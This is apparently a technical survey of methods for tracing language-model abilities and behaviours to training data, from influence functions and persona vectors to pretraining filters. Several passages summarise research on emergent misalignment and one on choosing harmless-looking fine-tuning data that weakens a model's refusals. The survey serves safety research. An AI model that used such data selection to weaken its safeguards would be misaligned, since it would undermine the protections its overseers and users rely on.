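The influence formula requires a measured quantity $f(\theta)$ that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and an ability is not such a quantity. Suppose we measure the ability to add and then multiply as the share of 200 problems a model gets right, and the model always gives its most probable answer. On one problem, it gives the correct answer, 156, a probability of 0.40 and the wrong answer, 165, a probability of 0.45. A tiny change to the parameters will not reverse that order, so the model will still answer 165. Its answers to nearly all the other problems will also stay the same, so the share has a gradient of zero and every document gets an influence score of zero.

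Researchers use the log-probability of "156" as a stand-in for the ability because it responds to tiny changes. But it measures how likely one particular text is, and many things besides the ability can make a text more likely.

### What one sample answer picks up

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, many of which depend on topic, phrasing and layout. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions how to get revenge on someone. The reply recommended a weapon, but it also mentioned identity checks, free-speech law and a statistic about customers. When they computed ordinary influence scores for this reply and grouped the training examples by theme, the leading themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

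Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, measured how much a question's wording affects which training examples are selected as relevant to it. They presented questions from five benchmarks in five ways, keeping the content the same, and each time used gradient similarity to select the most relevant 5% of a pool of fine-tuning examples. When they changed only the instructions on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the average overlap between two selections (the examples in both, divided by the examples in either) was 23% for one model and 18% for another. At 23%, two lists of 100 examples share about 37.

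To fix this, Gu and colleagues look for a layer whose gradients are large but vary little between rewordings. In both models, this was always a middle layer, which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that middle layers picked out more abstractly related documents. Using that layer and a measure of similarity in meaning roughly doubled the overlap on HellaSwag.

Shared format can be a useful clue, though. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues looked for harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen by their gradients raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were overrepresented among the chosen examples, so format may have helped weaken the refusals.

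### Averages and contrasts

Averaging the log-probability over many sample answers can reduce the effect of wording, because the peculiarities of individual answers tend to cancel out and what the answers share remains. Kou and colleagues did this with 100 correct solutions.

Reddy and colleagues tried this on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned a Mistral model and a Qwen model on insecure code and collected harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of these replies with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example had a higher average similarity to the replies than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance. Shared wording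 is unlikely to explain the Mistral result, since the insecure and secure code closely resemble each other.

Harmful replies still have plenty in common besides harm, such as being advice in English. Subtracting the log-probability of a wrong answer from that of a right one removes what the two share, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for grammar. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, extended this to many graded answers. They sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions from a misaligned model, and another model rated every reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). If $s_{qj}$ is the rating of reply $a_{qj}$ to question $q$, and $\bar{s}_q$ is the average rating for that question, the measured quantity is essentially

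$$f(\theta) = \sum_q \sum_j (\bar{s}_q - s_{qj}) \log p_\theta(a_{qj} \mid q)$$

If three replies have ratings of 1, 8 and 9, their average is 6 and their weights are 5, −2 and −3. The weights add up to zero, so a document that raises all three log-probabilities equally gets no credit. The ratings need not be smooth, because they are used only as fixed weights.

Paulo and colleagues tested the scores on a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples and retraining barely changed this rate. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. A classifier that rates how harmful a text is did worse at identifying which examples affected the rate. The results were the same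 when only half of the questions went into $f$, which suggests that the scores captured a general tendency and not just the model's behavior on those questions.

The choice of contrast also determines what counts as the ability. For the arithmetic problem, we could compare "156" with "165" after identical working. This comparison isolates the final calculation, but it gives no credit to documents that teach the working. To credit those documents, we would need to give the wrong answers faulty working too.

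### Measuring a concept inside the model

Concept Influence measures the model's internal state instead of the probability of its words. For each token the model processes, every layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Some concepts seem to correspond to a direction in these activations, and the dot product of the activations with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

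A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute one: average the activations for responses that show the trait, then subtract the average for responses that do not. If these averages at some layer are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (2, 0), though real activations have thousands of entries.

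Kowal and colleagues start with a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ and a reply $x$ from the fine-tuned model. If $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ is the activation for that reply, the measured quantity is

$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x; \theta)$$

This varies smoothly with the parameters, so its gradient can replace the usual query gradient:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

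A positive score means that giving example $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept in the model's activations for that reply. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign when they state this formula. They use EK-FAC for the Hessian, so the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary influence function.

### From influence to projection

Much simpler methods follow if we replace parts of this formula. Let $J_x$ contain the rates at which the activations for reply $x$ change with the parameters, and $J_z$ the same rates for example $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J_x^\top v$ and the gradient of the training loss is $J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, where $\nabla_a$ is the gradient with respect to the activations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

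$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues then also replace $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity, which leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. This expression no longer depends on the reply $x$, so only the direction $v$ represents the behaviour.

The term $-\nabla_a L(z)$ is the change in activations that would make the response in the training data more likely. A rough substitute is the difference between the activations for that response, $y$, and for the response the model would have written itself, $y'$. With $p$ for the example's prompt, this gives the *projection difference*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025):

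$$v^\top \left[a(p, y) - a(p, y')\right]$$

Dropping the second term leaves $v^\top a(p, y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the *vector filter*. It needs neither gradients nor text written by the model.

Suppose $v$ represents flattery. In one example, the training response has a projection of 3.0 onto $v$, and the model's own response to the same prompt has 2.8. In a second example, the projections are 2.0 and 0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, by 1.5 to 0.2. Training on the second example would probably increase flattery more, since the model already flatters in response to the first prompt.

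This derivation connects the methods but does not bound the error at any step. Replacing $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity assumes that training on one text moves the activations for another in the same way for every pair of texts. Retraining is therefore the best way to judge the projections.

### Filtering data that cause misalignment

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones and retrained. Another model rated the results from 0 to 100.

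For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on just the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected examples, according to a summary of *Concept Influence* from the research organisation FAR.AI.

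The projection methods did well on opinions and medical advice but were unreliable on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations are of little use for predicting the effect of training on it. The ranking of methods also varied by trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

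The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, leaving out the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter was thus about 20 times as fast as an influence function. It also did best on a real collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score, but an evil score of only 0.8.

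The experiments do not show that measuring a direction is generally better than measuring answers. The influence functions tested used up to five of the model's worst replies, without subtracting any aligned replies. With a contrast like Paulo and colleagues', they might have performed as well.

Projection also works on preference data, where each example has an accepted and a rejected response. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), investigated why a version of OLMo 2 had begun to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing across 150 such requests, then looked for training pairs whose accepted and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more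 than a gradient method or an AI judge did. Scoring the data cost about $30, versus $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

### Tracing a part of the model

Some abilities depend on a known component of the model, so researchers can measure how well that component works. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Its main target was the induction head, the central part of the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns.

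The test sequences are blocks of random tokens, with each block repeated. The measure is how much the head directly adds to the model's score for the token that continues the repetition, averaged over all positions and sequences. Because the tokens are random, no particular wording can dominate the result, which solves the problem with sample answers. The rest of the method is the usual influence formula with EK-FAC, restricted to that head's parameters.

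Scores for a finished model may miss how a circuit formed, so Chen and colleagues computed theirs for the period when the head forms. Their four Pythia models had 14 to 160 million parameters, and for the smallest they scored about a million training sequences. They then repeated that part of training, either ignoring the highest-scoring sequences or inserting extra copies of them. These made up roughly a tenth of the data.

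Ignoring the sequences slowed the head's development and duplicating them sped it up, while doing either with random sequences had little effect. Heads that attend to the preceding token gave similar results. Many of the top sequences for induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings. Chen and colleagues had another language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% by the end of the period, which suggests that the repetitive structure mattered more than the content.

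But the induction heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the top sequences. An induction head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the data during part of this period. The sequences therefore affected when the head formed, not whether it did. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a concept.

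To connect the head to an ability, Chen and colleagues measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50, a common measure of learning from context. Learning from context improved when they duplicated the top sequences and worsened when they ignored them. They call this causal evidence that induction heads support the ability. However, the intervention changed the training data for the whole model, so repetitive text might also have helped through other components. They acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

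The scores also omit indirect effects. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token, so a document could help by building that earlier head without its score reflecting this. The retraining evidence only covers models with up to 160 million parameters. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues only inspected the top sequences.

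### When the target is wrong

All these methods require somebody to have named the concept or found the component beforehand, and the name can be wrong. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many thousands of directions. They chose 126 directions that had shifted during fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as manipulation or sarcasm. They tested each by *steering*, or adding the direction to a model's activations as it writes. Only about a fifth made an aligned model misaligned, but randomly chosen directions almost never did, so the descriptions were informative.

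Even a direction that controls a behaviour may not lead to the data that cause it. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the successful directions, and found many stories about villains and domination. They fine-tuned models on the top pages for three of the directions, changing the pages only to fit a chat format. At most 4.6% of replies were then misaligned, and many others were incoherent. When they instead used question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages, up to 10.8% of replies were misaligned. Such pages could still have helped to form the directions in pretraining, which the experiment did not repeat.

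The responsible documents may also be missing from the dataset. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tried several scoring methods on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones. They removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

| Ranking method | Share of removed examples that were harmful | Misaligned replies after retraining |
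|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Projection onto a direction | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 general examples and looked for the sources of seven habits, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, whichever method they used. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. They suspect that the model had acquired most of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any chat data would bring them out.

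Most of these tests concern traits, which a direction can capture better than it can many abilities. A direction for arithmetic might be active whenever a model works on a sum, whether or not it gets the sum right. Documents that strengthen the direction could make the model more likely to calculate without making it more accurate. Steering could help to distinguish the topic from the ability. If adding the direction makes the model attempt more sums but produce no more correct answers, the direction represents the topic rather than the ability.

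## Can an ability be credited to a kind of data when no single document matters?

Chen and colleagues found that an induction head kept developing even when they ignored 95% of the data during part of its formation. The head must have come from the training data, but it did not depend on any particular sequence.

Redundancy can keep any single document from mattering. If documents A and B both explain long division and either one is enough for a model to learn it, their leave-one-out effects add up to zero, even though deleting both would remove the ability.

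The sum can also be too large. Suppose document A explains only multiplication, document B explains only subtraction, and long division requires both. Deleting either document removes the ability, so each gets full credit. In the table, 1 means the model can do long division.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
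| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The Shapley values add up to the right total in both cases, but they are the same in both, so you can't tell from them whether the documents duplicate or complete each other. They also spread credit over copies. If either document is enough and someone reposts A, each of the three documents gets a third of the credit, though the repost taught the model nothing new. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that people who repackage data can then take value from those who created the data. This matters less for tracing an ability, because the three values still add up to 1, the correct credit for explanations of long division as a kind of document.

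### Adding up influence scores

Influence functions usually score a group by adding up its members' scores, so they have the same weakness. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of documents. Let $f$ be the loss on the query, so that a negative change is an improvement. Adding a group $S$ to a training set of $N$ documents changes $f$ by about

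$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla f^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} u_i^\top H_f u_j, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$$

The first sum is the ordinary influence estimate. In the second, $H_f$ is the curvature of the query's loss. A pair's term is positive if the two documents shift the model in similar ways, so that their benefits overlap. Deletion changes the sign of only the first sum, so deleting a group of similar helpful documents does more damage than their separate scores suggest.

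The earlier model, which predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6, has a loss of 2 when the query is 5. The table shows how much the loss falls if we add more 6s.

| Added | Ordinary estimate | With interactions | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| Two 6s | 4 | 2 | 1.68 |

The ordinary estimate for two 6s is impossible because the loss cannot fall below zero. When the estimate includes interactions, each 6 is worth 1.5 alone, but the pair is worth 2 instead of 3. Some error remains because the method still assumes that the parameters move in a straight line as the documents gain weight.

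Heo and colleagues tested the correction by deleting groups of similar examples from six small classification and regression tasks and retraining. The correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects in every task, by up to 0.67. They also used it to select 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The examples with the highest individual scores made a worse training set than random ones, with an average score of 57.3 across seven tests compared with 63.0. Selecting examples with their interactions taken into account raised the average to 66.9. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, selecting by individual score did worst, with 19% correct compared with 47% for random selection.

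The correction still misses some redundant documents because it is built from the same estimated shifts, $u_i$. If saturation has reduced two documents' shifts to zero, their interaction is zero too. The correction also doesn't determine which documents to group together.

### Which kinds of text taught arithmetic?

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues could group documents by kind because they had written the arithmetic themselves. Half of the training text came from the web. The rest was divided equally, by number of tokens, among four families:

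- **Worked examples** state a problem in a fixed format and then give the result of each step.
- **Verbal procedures** describe the same steps in sentences.
- **Code traces** write them as lines of a program.
- **Primitive facts** state single operations, such as 412 + 6 = 418, and never carry a result forward.

The test order, addition and then multiplication, never appeared in training. The paper's main text mentions only one training order, multiplication and then addition, but its appendix lists five, including subtraction and then multiplication. The test was therefore closer to the training data than the main text suggests. The model that solved all 200 test problems had 152 million parameters, and one with 86 million solved 189.

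Lee and colleagues first tried to score every document over the smaller model's full run using MAGIC, the exact form of unrolled differentiation. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the method worked backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate would multiply it by about $10^{53}$, a factor too large for the usual 32-bit format, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient prevented the overflow but did not make the scores accurate. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure came from only 12 retrained models, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

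Shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for 100 more steps on new documents, and scored only those documents. They then repeated each stretch 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the documents each time.

| Test problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.99 |
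| 174 | 0.99 |

A plain dot product of gradients had an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 in the two training stretches of 152-million-parameter models where it was tested. The exact method also failed when the stretch was lengthened. In one series with the smaller model, its LDS fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400.

These scores explain much less than the whole ability. The stretches were side branches off the larger model's original 91,553-step run and used new documents, so they do not show which earlier documents the model had learned from. Accuracy rose by only a few problems within the stretches that Lee and colleagues checked. The scores predict small changes in loss, and the jump in accuracy came later.

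An individual document could be among the most helpful in one run and unimportant in another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same documents after changing only the batch size, the optimizer or the damping, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. The question of which document taught a model an ability may therefore have an answer only for one particular run.

Patterns across families did recur. To measure them, Lee and colleagues took the most helpful 5% of documents and the most harmful 5%, and divided each family's share of these by its share of all the documents. This ratio, called *lift*, would be 1 by chance. The table shows the lift for the stretch that began with 17 problems solved. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they deleted 12.5% of the documents and trained on the rest for eight passes.

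| Family | Lift, most helpful | Lift, most harmful | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random documents | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts were overrepresented at both extremes. This shows that they affect the loss strongly, but not that they help overall. Suppose four documents of one family have scores of +5, +4, −4 and −5, and four of another have +1 each. The first family fills both extremes but totals zero, while the second appears at neither extreme and totals 4. In Lee and colleagues' stretches, each family's average score was small and changed sign from one stretch to another. Measuring a family's net benefit requires deleting it.

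Deleting worked examples had the clearest effect. The model solved 17 problems at the start and none at the end in all three runs, compared with an average of 148 after random deletion. But worked examples were also the only family in the test's format, and format mattered a lot in other results. The models trained on arithmetic solved up to 99% of one set of problems written as formulas or in the training data's verbal style, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. A model that had never seen worked examples might be able to add and multiply but fail to write its answer in the required form. Giving it the same problems as code traces could test this, but Lee and colleagues did not include the models from the deletion experiment in their tests of other formats.

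Deleting the primitive-fact documents had a smaller effect, but one that is easier to interpret. The model solved 22 fewer problems without them, even though they share neither the test's format nor its chain of steps, so they probably helped by teaching the operations themselves. The smaller model solved about 9 fewer, which could be due to chance.

The small losses for code traces and verbal procedures do not show that these families were useless. They spell out the same kind of calculation, so either might have made up for the loss of the other, like the two explanations of long division. Lee and colleagues deleted one family at a time, which cannot detect this. With only five kinds of data, there are just 32 possible combinations, so one could train on every combination and compute exact Shapley values. (The gain from deleting web text has a simpler explanation: it raised the share of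 arithmetic in what remained from 50% to 57%.)

A kind of data can also contribute to a model's arithmetic ability without containing any arithmetic. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then trained both on arithmetic for the same 800 steps. The model pretrained on code solved 130 test problems, compared with 26 for the model pretrained on web text, although a model trained only on code solved none. Attribution scores for the arithmetic stage would not reflect the code's contribution, because the model was trained on the code before that stage began.

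### Removing a subject from pretraining

Some researchers have deleted whole subjects from much larger collections of training text, usually to stop models from learning something dangerous. Their experiments also test whether text about a subject causes an ability, because they compare models that differ mainly in whether they were trained on text about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They replaced the lost text by repeating some of what remained. When the models scored each possible answer separately, accuracy on questions about such threats fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance. When the models were shown all the options together, it fell only from 43%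 to 35%, perhaps because a model can sometimes guess from the options alone. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The filtered models could still answer similar questions well if the prompt included a passage with the necessary information. The deleted documents had therefore supplied facts, while the ability to read a technical passage and answer questions from it came from other text. It is less clear which of the deleted documents supplied the facts. In a test on labelled documents, only 44% of those that the word list flagged were about the target topics, so deleted text on other topics may have contributed too.

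O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Tice and colleagues' results are a partial exception, since removing discussion of AI made their model choose misaligned actions less often.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering individual tokens lowered scores in biology slightly and did not noticeably affect other subjects. Some abilities related to medicine survived. A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal states could still distinguish medical from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, though it had more trouble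 telling neurology from infectious disease.

The experiment also shows that a whole document can be too large a unit for assigning credit. Removing all the documents classified as medical left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing medical tokens wherever they occurred left it only as good as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Medical phrases also appear in documents on other subjects, where a filter for whole documents either misses them or deletes a lot of unrelated text. When the two methods reduced the medical ability of 521-million-parameter models equally, filtering tokens reduced their ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

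Rathi and Radford's filter targeted text that contains medical knowledge. They point out that other text might influence medical ability without containing such knowledge. Their results show that the models needed the recognisably medical text to do well on the exams, but not that this text would have been enough by itself.

Putting back only part of the removed data tests whether that smaller group is enough. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language. About 2% of the documents contained both. The table shows the average translation score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

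| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| Without bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| With only direct translations put back | 20.2 |
| With only documents that mix languages put back | 12.4 |

Direct translations, such as a property listing in English and French, made up 14% of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3% of the data. Restoring them brought back most of the lost translation quality. Documents that mix languages without translating were five times as common, but restoring them helped much less. Without bilingual documents, performance on answering questions across languages fell by about 10%, and results on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Translation and answering questions across languages therefore had different sources, though both seem to depend on connecting languages.

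The importance of a kind of data may also depend on model size. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reports that removing translation pairs hurt a model with 1 billion parameters much more than one with 8 billion, though the larger model was probably undertrained. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical data had a greater effect on larger models.

### What the rest of the data contributes

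In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of an ability models learn from the remaining data when examples of it are withheld. They trained chess models on games without checks, then tested them on the first check in other games. These models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks could choose a good reply from what they knew about chess in general.

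They lacked the rule that a player must respond to check. In a related experiment, a model received the replies to check as input but was not trained to predict them. It assigned 48% of its probability to moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Marosi and Antal also propose a formula for dividing the credit. Compare models that are equally good at predicting other positions, and let $q$ be the fraction of the ability's own examples that provide a training signal. The odds of a legal reply to check are then

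$$\text{odds}(q) = q \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-q) \cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

Suppose the odds of a legal reply are 20 to 1 with all the examples and 2 to 1 with none. Keeping 10% of the examples gives odds of $0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$ to 1. The probability of a legal reply falls from 95% to 79%, compared with 67% with no examples. The rest of the data accounts for $\text{odds}(0)/\text{odds}(1)$, here a tenth of the full odds. In the chess models, this share fell from about 13% to 1.4% as the models improved. The formula predicted the results closely for chess and reasonably well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it was much less accurate for other abilities, such as matching brackets.

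To find the source of the indirect contribution, they removed the training signal for another group of positions, in which the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it. This reduced the estimated contribution of the rest of the data by 63%, while removing other groups chosen at random reduced it by 33% or 19%. Part of the credit for responding to check therefore belongs to positions without a check, which a search for checks would miss.

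If the withheld examples return late in training, a few of them can have a large effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only 3% of the usual text about Rust, a programming language, predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. After the text returned, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. An attribution method that covered only this last stage would credit those few documents, even though earlier training had made them so effective. In chess, relearning the true rule took far less data than learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, so the models were prepared for the true rule in particular.

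Returning data late in training does not always restore an ability, however. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text. It learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", reaching 94% accuracy on such prompts, but later in the same run it switched to "he" almost every time. The supporting examples were still in the data, but "he" was much more common overall. When trained on children's stories, where supporting examples were frequent, the model kept the rule. Adding supporting examples to the web text after the collapse did not bring the rule back, even at three times their frequency in the stories. Marosi and Antal saw rapid recovery in chess models of about the same size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the rule did not return because the model was still training on web text that contained the competing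 pattern.

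## Can attribution run in reverse and find abilities nobody asked about?

Imagine a table of influence scores with a row for each query and a column for each document.

| Query | Page of sums | Article on Warsaw | Record of chess games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 + 6 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capital of Poland | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Ordinary attribution means reading along a row of the table to find the documents behind one answer. Reading down a column shows what a document affects, but only among the queries in the table. The table has no query about chess, so the model may have become good at predicting chess moves from the chess games even though the entries under them are zero.

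Reverse attribution has to work without a query. The influence formula suggests this is possible, because document $z$ enters it only through $u_z = H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which does not depend on the query. Two documents with the same $u_z$ therefore have the same score on every query, including queries nobody has thought of. So we can compare documents by their $u_z$ and group those that would affect the same behaviours, without knowing what the behaviours are. Somebody then has to read the documents in each group to work out what the model learned from them.

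In practice, no two documents have exactly the same gradient, and two with similar gradients can still differ in their influence on a query that is sensitive to the difference. The results therefore depend on how one measures similarity and how similar documents must be to belong to the same group.

### Grouping tokens by gradient

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), introduced an early method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients. Their theory is that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or *quanta*, each of which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a way of doing sums. If a model uses the same quantum to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should involve the same parameters. Similar gradients are therefore a crude sign that the model predicts both tokens in the same way.

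They used the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They selected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above 90%. They computed the gradient for each token and divided it by its length, because well-predicted tokens have very small gradients and only the direction matters.

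Next, they measured the cosine $c$ between every pair of gradients and converted it to an angular similarity:

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

The similarity is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with stronger links between more similar tokens and cuts the network where the links are weak. The user chooses the number of groups, and the paper's examples come from a run with 400.

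Many of the groups made sense, though not all. In most of them, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for the same reason. A few groups followed a more abstract rule. In one, the model continued different numerical sequences, always by adding one to the last number. That is an ability in the sense used here, and the method found it without a query about sequences.

The theory also predicts that if some quanta are useful much more often than others, group sizes will follow a power law, with an exponent of about −1.08 for these models. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That result fits the theory, but it would also fit many others.

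They call the method neither very principled nor scalable. Comparing all pairs of 10,000 tokens means computing 100 million similarities, and a million tokens would require a trillion. Putting each token in one group also assumes that the model needs only one quantum to predict it, which they consider unlikely. The loss on individual tokens usually improved at several model sizes, as one would expect if several quanta each helped a little.

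### Separating what one example teaches

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents POLCA, a method for handling tokens that depend on several abilities. POLCA groups examples by when the model improves on them, separately for different directions in which the parameters move.

The first step is to choose the directions. At regular points in training, software finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding the directions it has already chosen. The next step is to divide each change in an example's loss among these directions. For example $x$ between steps $t$ and $t+1$,

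$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \left(b^\top \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b^\top(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\right)$$

where $b$ runs over the directions. (POLCA also adds a correction for curvature.) Suppose the parameters move by 0.2 along one direction, where the example's loss has a slope of −3, and by 0.1 along another, where the slope is +1. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.1. An ordinary loss curve would show only the net fall of 0.5.

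POLCA adds up these changes over time, which gives each example one curve per direction. It then groups examples whose curves have a similar shape. An example can belong to different groups for different directions, so it can depend on several abilities.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They analysed 5,000 digits from the answers to 1,250 problems held out of training. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they required carrying a 1. The table shows the largest share of carries in any group.

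| What the groups were based on | Largest share of carries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 |
| Loss change due to each single parameter | 0.792 |
| POLCA | 0.973 |

In random sums, a 1 carries into any position after the units about half the time, so a share of 0.514 is no better than chance. POLCA therefore isolated carrying without labels for it. But Kangaslahti and colleagues knew to look for carrying, and the table reports the best group out of many. Someone who did not know how addition works would have had to notice that group among the rest and recognise what its digits had in common.

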